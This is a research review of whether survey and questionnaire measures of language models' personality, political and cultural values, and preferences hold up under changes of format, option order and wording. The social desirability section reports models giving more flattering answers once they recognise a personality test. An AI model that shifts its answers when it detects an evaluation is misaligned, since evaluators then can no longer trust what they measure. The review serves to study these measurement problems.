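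One of their results is harder to explain by bias. Averaged over the nine models, scores were above the midpoint for openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and fairness, and below it for sadistic impulses, social dominance and moral disengagement (making excuses for harmful acts). A general tendency to choose high numbers would raise all of these scores wherever the items are forward-keyed, so the answers must depend partly on the items' content. Even if bias explains a large share of the differences between models, the models could still have this sort of profile in common.

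Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to separate stable bias from stable differences in how models respond to content. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, and repeated every rating five times. They then split each rating into four parts:

- the rating that the models share for that word
- the model's general tendency to give high or low ratings
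- the model's own deviation for that particular word
- noise, which differs between repetitions.

A model that rates every word one point higher than the others do is showing bias, while one that consistently rates "knife" higher and "candle" lower is showing word-specific deviations. Such deviations made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems. They also formed a pattern, since a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations.

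This is better evidence of individual differences than the ability to identify a model. Kriegmair and Wulff mention another program that identified which model had written a text with 97% accuracy, but mostly from the model's characteristic phrases and formatting. Response habits can also affect their own method. If the models rate two words 7 and 3 on average and one model rates them 8 and 2, that model has no general lean towards high or low numbers, so the differences count as word-specific. But the model might just use the ends of the scale more often.

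Every repetition also used the same prompt, so an effect of the format on ratings of particular words would count as individuality too. Rating words is also very different from having a personality trait, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences in ratings predict how models behave.

### Answers that make a good impression

The shared profile that Shao and colleagues found is also flattering. People often choose answers that make them look good, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. Unlike the response bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation, this bias depends on what the item says. A respondent who wants to appear calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool". These answers go in opposite directions, as they would for someone who really is calm, so the equation counts the effect as part of the trait and balanced keying does not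 remove it.

Some of the 10% to 19% of variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits could therefore come from differences in how strongly the models favor socially desirable answers. If all the models had the same bias, it would not show up in this variation.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to make the bias visible. They gave models from 2023 and early 2024 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many questions they put in each prompt. GPT-4's average scores were:

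| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five scores moved in the direction people generally consider desirable, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. The likely reason is that several questions together reveal what kind of test it is. When Salecha and colleagues showed GPT-4 five random questions and asked where they came from, it identified a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 about the test in the prompt changed its answer to a single question about as much as asking five at once did. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

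They also checked whether the shift was only a growing tendency to agree. If it were, scores on a fully reverse-keyed version would move in the undesirable direction. Those scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.37 points on average, compared with 0.76 on a fully forward-keyed version. If the two effects simply add up, averaging these figures cancels the change in agreement and leaves a desirability effect of about 0.57 points. This estimate is rough because the reverse-keyed version relied on negations.

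These results may explain part of the contrast between the two 2026 questionnaire studies. Meyer and colleagues asked each item in a new chat in their main test, and their models' trait estimates stayed near the midpoint, as GPT-4's scores mostly did when each prompt contained one question. Shao and colleagues also asked the items one at a time, but their prompt named the questionnaire, which may have been enough to bring out more desirable answers. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also tested different models.

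Without evidence about GPT-4's behavior, the questionnaire can't show which of its two profiles is right. In people, social desirability bias hides how they usually behave. But developers train chatbots to be polite and calm, so the more flattering profile might better describe how GPT-4 treats its users.

Newer models can also shift their scores when told to make a good impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented characters to play, each with known Big Five levels. The models answered once honestly and once to make the character look as good as possible. When they rated statements one at a time, the instruction to look good significantly shifted all five traits in the desirable direction for all nine models.

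Okada and colleagues then paired equally desirable statements about different traits and asked the models which one described their character better, and by how much. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the assigned characters somewhat less closely than before, though the correlation mostly stayed above 0.5. Some of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. Because the models were playing characters and were explicitly told to make a good impression, the study shows how easily desirability can distort a rating scale, but not how much it distorts a model's answers without such instructions.

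## Do measured political and cultural values survive?

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes two main ways researchers infer a model's values from its survey answers. Some tests have a scoring key that converts each answer into points, as in a personality questionnaire. For opinion polls, researchers usually compare the model's answers with those of human groups, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Changes in format can distort the results of both methods.

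### Which people does a model resemble?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) ran an early test of the comparison with human groups in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they read the probabilities that the models assigned to the option letters. They compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

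They measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the k options with *normalised entropy*:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

An even spread gives 1, and putting all the probability on one option gives 0. With two options, a 90/10 split gives about 0.47.

The entropy of people's answers varies a lot from question to question. People split almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A given model's entropy was similar on both questions, which suggests that its answers depended little on what the question was about.

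Much of the difference between models came from a bias toward the answer labeled A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, put the answer texts in every possible order (or a large sample of orders), and measured how far the average probability of A exceeded an even share. With two options, a model that always picks A would exceed it by 0.5. All the models had a substantial bias toward A, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Models still favored A when the researchers moved the letter to other positions, so the bias was at least partly toward the letter and not just the first position.

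When the researchers averaged over all answer orders to cancel this bias, models without instruction training spread their answers almost evenly across the options, whatever the question or model size. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more between questions but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

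Near-uniform answers can make a model seem to share a group's views. Suppose a model splits 50/50 on every yes/no question, while one group answers "yes" 55% of the time and another 90%. The model's answers are 5 points away from the first group's and 40 points away from the second's, so it appears to represent the first group better, although its answers favor neither option.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real surveys, including the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The closer a group's answers were to an even split, the more the models seemed to resemble that group. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without instruction training were most like people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Those are the income, ideology and religion groups whose answers to these questions are most evenly split, so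 the reported resemblance reflects how the groups answered more than it reflects anything about the models.

Three large chat models (Llama 2 70B and two versions of Llama 3) did not follow the pattern on the Pew questions before the correction for order. An even split is a reasonable answer when a model has to state its sex and has no character to play. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that training a model on survey data brings its answers closer to those of human groups, so near-uniform answers are not inevitable.

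The direction of the bias differs between studies. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They applied ten changes to the wording and answer options and collected over 167,000 simulated interviews. Didenko and colleagues cite this study as evidence of recency bias, a tendency to choose the last option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a pull toward the option labeled A, which is the opposite bias when the list starts with A. To correct for order, a researcher therefore has to measure the bias in each model rather than assume its direction.

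### Forced and open answers

The Political Compass Test is a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A scoring key converts the answers into a position on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

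In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts that forced the model to choose one of the test's four options. Only three tested robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompt.

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the answer options without requiring them to choose one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a usable answer 75.8% of the time. Three of the four GPT models gave none. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers and found that 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and only 6% were refusals to answer. If a model usually replies with a balanced discussion, the side it takes when forced to choose is weak evidence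 of a political leaning.

The wording of the instruction that pressures a model to answer also matters. The mildest instruction was to answer only with the label, and the strongest added that the researcher would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers at least 80.6% of the time under every instruction, while GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with the threats.

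Röttger and colleagues then tried ten very small rewordings of the opening question on the two models that complied most, one version each of Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. One rewording, for example, asked for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". In the table, negative numbers mean left-wing and libertarian.

| Model | Wording | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
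| GPT-3.5 | "state your opinion" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each of these shifts is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions depending on the wording, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models still landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with all ten wordings.

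The last experiment dropped the answer options. The models instead had to take a clear stance on each proposition in a text such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions in most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them in most of the open ones. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues describe the overall shift as a move towards right-wing and libertarian positions. However, the answers only ever shift from agreement to disagreement, which also looks like a response bias. If a model tends to agree when it picks from a list and disagree when it writes an essay, the political direction of the shift will depend on which propositions it agreed with at the start. An older result that Röttger and colleagues cite fits this explanation. When Hartmann's team negated the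 propositions, GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quarter of the chart but moved much closer to the centre, as it would if it had a real leaning and some bias towards agreement.

These models are now several generations old, and later evidence on open answers is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite the 2026 study STONIC, which compared a value questionnaire with free-text responses to everyday situations. Within the same model, the value rankings from the two methods had a median correlation of only 0.04. Didenko and colleagues also cite Moore's team, who found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

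### Shifts as large as the differences between countries

The natural way to judge the size of a format effect on measured cultural values is to compare it with the differences between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 opinion questions for which they had human answers from 15 countries.

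One question was "How important is religion in your life?", with four options from "very important" to "not at all important". Khan and colleagues listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked the model to reply with either an option's number or its full text. After they rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114.

One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a model that moves one step in the same direction on a third of the questions shifts its average by 0.111, about one standard deviation between countries. Both format changes significantly altered all five models' answers, and the average shift often exceeded 0.114. Whether a model's values appear closer to Germany's than to Nigeria's could therefore depend on which end of the scale comes first.

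As with the personality scales, some of the shift from reversing the options may come from models repeating a number after its meaning has changed. Asking for an option's text instead of its number is a cleaner test because the options keep their order and meaning.

Khan and colleagues also used a hiring task to look for cultural preferences without asking the models about their values. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of real cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This produced 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then evaluated the letters. In one comparison, they either said which letter they preferred or rated each letter separately. In another, they either gave only a rating or also explained it. The table gives the effect of each change on a preference scale from −1 to 1, with results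 significant at the 1% level in bold.

| Cultural dimension | Comparing letters or rating them separately | Giving reasons or only a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | **0.168** | **0.487** |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | **0.770** |
| Masculinity or femininity | **0.076** | **0.283** |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.025 | 0.015 |
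| Avoidance of uncertainty | **0.102** | 0.298 |

Each change significantly altered the measured preference on three of the six dimensions. The number of points on the rating scale mattered less, with effects between 0.031 and 0.088. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant had effects of up to 0.367.

The effect sizes need some caution because the formula that Khan and colleagues give multiplies each condition's average by its share of the ratings before subtracting one from the other. This halves the true difference when the two groups are the same size, and can produce an effect from equal averages when they aren't. The significance tests avoid this problem because they compare each effect with those that appear when the ratings are shuffled at random between conditions.

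Some of these conditions also change more than the format. Comparing two letters is a different task from judging one, and a tendency to prefer "Cover Letter A" can affect only the comparison. Requiring reasons may change how the model reaches its rating, but this is unclear because the printed prompt's instructions put the reasoning first and its answer form puts the rating first. The hiring results are therefore good evidence that a cultural preference found with one procedure may not appear with another, but weaker evidence about the effect of layout alone.

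Models told to answer as someone from a particular country matched that country's opinions less closely, on average, than people from other countries did. Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the human data, it was still 1.94 times as large.

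### Are opinions more fragile than facts?

The studies of factual questions left open whether opinions are more sensitive to format. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues compared factual and opinion questions directly in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026). They used three sets of questions with correct answers, including MMLU and ARC, and three without, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at a temperature of zero.

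For each question, they wrote several versions of the prompt and recorded how often the model gave its most common answer:

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

Here n_i(y) is the number of versions of question i that led to answer y, and N_i is the number of versions with a valid answer. If a model chooses "agree" in four of five versions, its consistency is 0.8. The minimum is above zero, because answers spread evenly over four options still give 0.25.

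Averaged over all changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The gap depended on the type of change:

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order (doubtful) | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Separators, spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
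| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order look too low. To compare answers across orders, a researcher has to convert each letter back to the option it labelled. Kamal and colleagues describe this step for changed labels, where "1" and "A" can mean the same option. For shuffled options, they say only that they tracked the correct answer when there was one, so it is unclear how they compared answers to opinion questions.

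Suppose a model always chooses "agree", and four rotations put that option beside A, B, C and D in turn. The model's consistency is 1 if the researcher compares the text of its answers, but only 0.25 if the researcher compares the letters, which makes a perfectly stable model look completely unstable. The reported 0.328 is close to 0.25.

The figure for factual questions is also hard to believe. Current models answer most of the school science questions in ARC correctly, and a model that answers a question correctly in every order must choose the same text each time. When Song, Zheng and colleagues reversed the options on much harder questions, even GLM-5.3-Flash kept nearly two thirds of its answers.

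The overall averages include the doubtful figures. Without them, the other six rows average 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinion questions, which narrows the gap from 0.062 to 0.046. Nearly half of the remaining gap comes from changes to separators, spacing and capitals, which don't alter the meaning. Replacing words with near-synonyms had almost the same small effect on both types of question.

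Some of the gap may come from the answer scales. Switching between the adjacent options "agree" and "strongly agree" lowers consistency as much as switching from "agree" to "disagree", and factual questions usually have no such adjacent options. The analysis also shows a sign of carelessness, since the statistical tests that Kamal and colleagues report for each whole dataset are identical to those for Gemma alone. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that format matters most when a model has no strongly preferred answer. It is also a good reason not to assume that format effects on political or cultural surveys are as small as those on current factual benchmarks.

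### When scores move but the ranking holds

A benchmark could still be useful for comparing models if a change of conditions moved every model's score by a similar amount. It might correctly show that one model is more secular than another, even if its scores didn't support a claim like "model X is 70% secular". In September 2026, Didenko and colleagues tested whether scores move together in this way, using GYROval and twenty models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek.

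Each of the 224 scenarios offers two reasonable courses of action. Half contrast sacred with secular values, and the other half contrast obedience with emancipation, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. A model's score on each axis is the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side.

Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately under each condition, then measured how well the rankings agreed with *Kendall's W*. For m rankings of n models, without ties, it is:

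$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 when the rankings are identical, because the totals are then as far apart as possible. It falls when the rankings disagree, because models then get a mix of high and low ranks, which brings their totals closer together.

For example, one condition ranks three models 1, 2 and 3, and another ranks them 1, 3 and 2. The sums are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. W is then (12 × 6) / (4 × 24) = 0.75. That sounds high, but random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is already 0.5 for two rankings. Each W therefore has to be compared with its own chance level:

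| What varied | Conditions | Models | W by chance | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme of the scenario | 7 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| English or Russian | 2 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All eight W values are well above what random rankings would produce. Agreement was weakest between roles on the secular axis, where W corresponds to an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of rankings. Perfect agreement wasn't possible there because each role had its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been about 0.56 even if the role had not affected the ranking.

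Scores varied a lot between scenarios. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when they acted as an agent for someone, and 80% of the time when they judged another person's behavior. The average for each theme ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. Didenko and colleagues emphasise these shifts of more than 20% of the scale, which come from different scenarios rather than new layouts of the same one. When only the language of the scenarios changed, scores moved by about three points on average. When five models also answered with written reasoning, 90% to 97% of the choices stayed the same.

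Only models at the top and bottom of the ranking kept roughly the same place across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. Models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th on the emancipative axis in one role and 4th in another. Some models' scores were also much steadier than others', with DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varying by only 7 points between roles, compared with 46 points for GigaChat 2 Max.

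Whether this counts as stability depends on the standard. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Trhlik's team that found an average W of 0.66 across five settings, close to the values Didenko's team found for roles. Trhlik's team concluded that the ranking of models did not hold across settings. The two teams' conclusions differ partly because the models Trhlik's team tested had nearly equal scores, so small shifts could change their order.

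GYROval's biggest weakness on the question of format is that Didenko and colleagues used one template and always listed the options in the same order. In the 141 scenarios where they could identify the secular or emancipative option from its wording, that option came second 129 times (91.5%). A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role, theme and language, and its high rank would be stable because of the option order rather than the model's values.

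Such a bias could be large enough to matter. Suppose two models have the same values and are both undecided on 20% of the scenarios. When undecided, one always picks the first option and the other always picks the second. If the same 91.5% applies to those scenarios, their scores would differ by 0.2 × (0.915 − 0.085), or about 17 points, compared with a range of 29 points across all twenty models.

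Didenko and colleagues tried both orders of the options in a pilot study and found no substantial effect, but they have no record of which models or how many scenarios they used. They plan to repeat the test in both orders on some of the models.

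## Do forced choices reveal stable preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair of outcomes in both orders, which avoids GYROval's problem of a fixed option order. Choosing between two outcomes also requires no rating scale, so a tendency to give high ratings can't affect the choice. They conclude from these choices that large models have coherent value systems, and that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others.

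### From choices to utilities

The 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, form 124,750 possible pairs, so software chooses which to test. It starts with a random selection, estimates the utilities, and then selects pairs whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. Most of the experiments run each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, so a weak preference can show up as a mixture of answers. If a model picks the kayak over $10 in nine of ten answers when the kayak comes first, and in seven of ten when it comes second, the combined figure is 16 out of 20, or 0.8.

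A *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, turns these figures into utilities. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing the option with the higher mean is Φ(1), or 0.84. If both variances are 2, it falls to Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Software searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If a model chose incoherently, no set of utilities would fit well.

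The utilities of larger models predicted their remaining choices better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in less than 1% of cases. When they answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested format changes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They varied the capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and option labels, reworded the question, translated it, and placed it after unrelated programming text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the broad order of outcomes doesn't depend on the format. However, a correlation over such a wide range of outcomes mostly reflects the large differences in utility, so it can stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities swap places.

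Some of their best-known results depend on finer differences. To compare quantities, such as numbers of lives in different countries, they fit a curve for each good:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Two quantities have the same value to the model when their curves give the same utility. If both goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. If a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about 10 to 1, and a difference of 1.5 gives about 20 to 1. The fitted utilities run from roughly −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.35 would barely affect the overall correlation but would double the exchange rate. Establishing the reported rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o therefore requires much more precise measurement than establishing that GPT-4o prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact.

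### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Order effects were rarer in larger models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still chose the same letter for some pairs when the two options were swapped. When they had no clear favorite, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it improved the fit of the utilities across many models.

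As further evidence, they give an example in which GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car and answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. GPT-4o clearly has a preference about money and cars, so they interpret "always A" at $3,000 as a sign that the two are about equally good.

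A fixed bias would produce the same results. Suppose the probability of choosing the first option depends on the utility gap g (the first option's utility minus the second's) and a constant bias b towards the first option:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g + b)}}$$

The table shows how often a model with a bias of 2 would choose outcome X over outcome Y. The gap is X's utility minus Y's.

| Gap | X listed first | X listed second | Average | Without bias |
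|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **0.5** | **0.92** | **0.18** | **0.55** | **0.62** |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With a gap of 0.5, the model picks the first option 92% of the time when X is listed first and 82% of the time when X is listed second. The model prefers X and would choose it 62% of the time without the bias, but its answers look like "always A", and its average rate of choosing X across the two orders is 55%, which looks like indifference. With ten answers per order, that average has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a researcher couldn't distinguish it from 50% for a single pair.

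The same statistical model would also reproduce the car example. The bias determines which answer is more frequent only while the utility gap is smaller than 2. If $3,000 and the car are 0.5 apart, the language model mostly answers "A" in both orders. With much more or much less money, the gap exceeds 2, and the language model usually chooses the same option in both orders. Averaging over the two orders would also improve the fit, because a utility gap alone cannot produce both 0.92 and 0.18.

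The evidence shows that a model with order effects can still have preferences, but it does not support the argument's other claim, that a model is indifferent whenever it gives the same letter in both orders.

Log-odds could help separate the two explanations. In the row with a gap of 0.5, the log-odds of choosing X are 2.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. Their average is the gap of 0.5, and half their difference is the bias of 2. A fixed bias should be the same size in every pair. If the model uses "A" only to express indifference, the bias should disappear in pairs where the model has a clear favorite. Ten sampled answers are too few to tell 0.95 from 1.00, but the model's token probabilities could show the difference.

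If the bias is fixed, averaging the probabilities keeps the outcomes in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them. Treating the averages in the table as unbiased choices would give an estimated gap of 0.21 when the true gap is 0.5, and 3.7 when it is 5. Small gaps shrink by the largest proportion, and the software is designed to select pairs of outcomes with similar utilities.

### How large is the bias in practice?

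A bias of 2 is realistic. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose for a user between two Hong Kong hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. From 240 choices, they estimated how much each feature influenced a model, using a formula like the one above with a constant for position. The constant favored the first room by 1.98 for Llama 3.3 70B and by 2.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

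How much such a bias matters depends on how strongly the model responds to everything else. Dividing the constant by the effect of price expresses the bias in money. For Llama, being listed first had about the same effect as a discount of HK$960, on rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. For Gemini, the equivalent discount was only about HK$100, because Gemini responded much more strongly to price. Some smaller models chose the first room whatever its features, which made it impossible to estimate sensible values.

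The researchers then swapped the two rooms in every question and estimated again how much extra each model would pay for a harbour view:

| Model | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$511 | HK$193 |
| GPT-4o | HK$116 | HK$365 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$264 | HK$241 |

Llama had the highest estimated value for the view in one order, and GPT-4o had the highest in the other. A fixed position bias shouldn't cause this change, because the formula already includes a constant for position. Some of the shift is probably due to imprecise estimates, since GPT-4o's original figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Gemini's results suggest that order can have little effect on these estimates in a recent large model.

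The amount of description also mattered. The prompt explained that the hotel club served breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed this explanation, the average value of club access fell by almost half for all three models. The change removed information, so it wasn't purely a change of format, but it shows that an estimated preference can depend on how fully the researcher describes each option.

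### Would a neutral option solve the problem?

If "always A" expresses indifference, most order-dependent answers should become neutral when a neutral option is available. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this from November 2026. Four judge models compared pairs of similarly long summaries of 200 science articles, with each pair shown in both orders. The article came either before or after the summaries, which gave eight combinations of judge and layout.

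The table shows the percentage of pairs for which a judge gave different verdicts in the two orders. With the neutral option, this includes pairs that the judge called "Equal" in only one order.

| Judge | Article first, forced | Article first, with "Equal" | Article last, forced | Article last, with "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.0 | 37.7 | 45.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 57.2 |
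| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2 | 38.6 | 23.7 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 30.8 |

Disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5 mini with the article first, the share of pairs where the verdict switched from one summary to the other fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, as expected if indifference explained the switches. But another 26.4% of pairs were judged "Equal" in one order but not the other, so the neutral answer also depended on order.

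DeepSeek's results are harder to explain by indifference. When the article came first, DeepSeek chose "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose by almost 17 points. Offering "Equal" made it choose the first summary more often.

The preferred position also changed with the layout. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. A model that had learned to say "A" when indifferent probably wouldn't switch to "B" because the article had moved. Judging summaries is not the same as expressing a preference, though, since one summary may really be better.

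When the judges assessed each quality separately, such as fluency or informativeness, disagreement fell by 44% to 65% if they also wrote an analysis before choosing and could answer "Equal". Much of the agreement came from "Equal" answers, which the judges gave in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They consistently chose one summary in only 9% to 29%.

### Does GPT-4o value all lives equally?

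Khan and colleagues tested how a neutral option affects the evidence for the claim about lives in different countries. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries, presenting each pair of countries in both orders. One version used a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. The researchers conclude that the apparent hierarchy depended on forcing a choice. They averaged ratings, whereas the exchange-rate analysis fitted curves to different numbers of lives, but they also found that GPT-4o ranks countries when it has no neutral option.

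The neutral answer is arguably more accurate, because a four-point scale gives a model no way to answer that lives are equal. A person forced to choose between two identical coins would pick one without valuing it more. Similarly, a slight leaning, or a habit associated with a country's name, could produce a ranking even if the model would never act on that ranking when it had an alternative.

However, developers train chatbots to avoid discriminating between groups, and the neutral answer may come from that training. Mazeika and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A model could give the approved answer to an obvious question about equality and still favor some countries in less obvious ways. GPT-4o's answers were perfectly uniform, which fits applying a general rule such as "all lives are equal" better than weighing each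 pair separately.

But a trained answer isn't necessarily false. All of a chatbot's dispositions come from training, and a person who believes in equality would also give the same answer every time. It is better to judge the two answers by what they predict. The neutral answer is probably the better predictor of what GPT-4o will do when it can decline to rank people, while the forced one may be the better predictor for a task where it has to choose.

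Offering unequal numbers of lives would be a sharper test. If GPT-4o really values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should choose to save one Japanese person over five Americans, whereas it should save the five if it values all lives equally. The model could express either preference without a neutral option, and a researcher could ask the question in both orders.

### Can one ranking explain the choices?

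A utility model also assumes that a language model's choices come from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) challenged this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open models four sets of 50 items. For two sets, the models judged which joke was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. For the other two, they answered questions with correct answers, about which US city has more people or which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

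In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking of the three people can produce all of these choices unless chance or some bias also affects them.

They tested whether chance alone could explain the inconsistent choices, using a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 0.2. They averaged the shortfalls over all triples of options and compared the average with what sampling noise around a single ranking would produce. The observed shortfalls were significantly larger for nearly all models and tasks.

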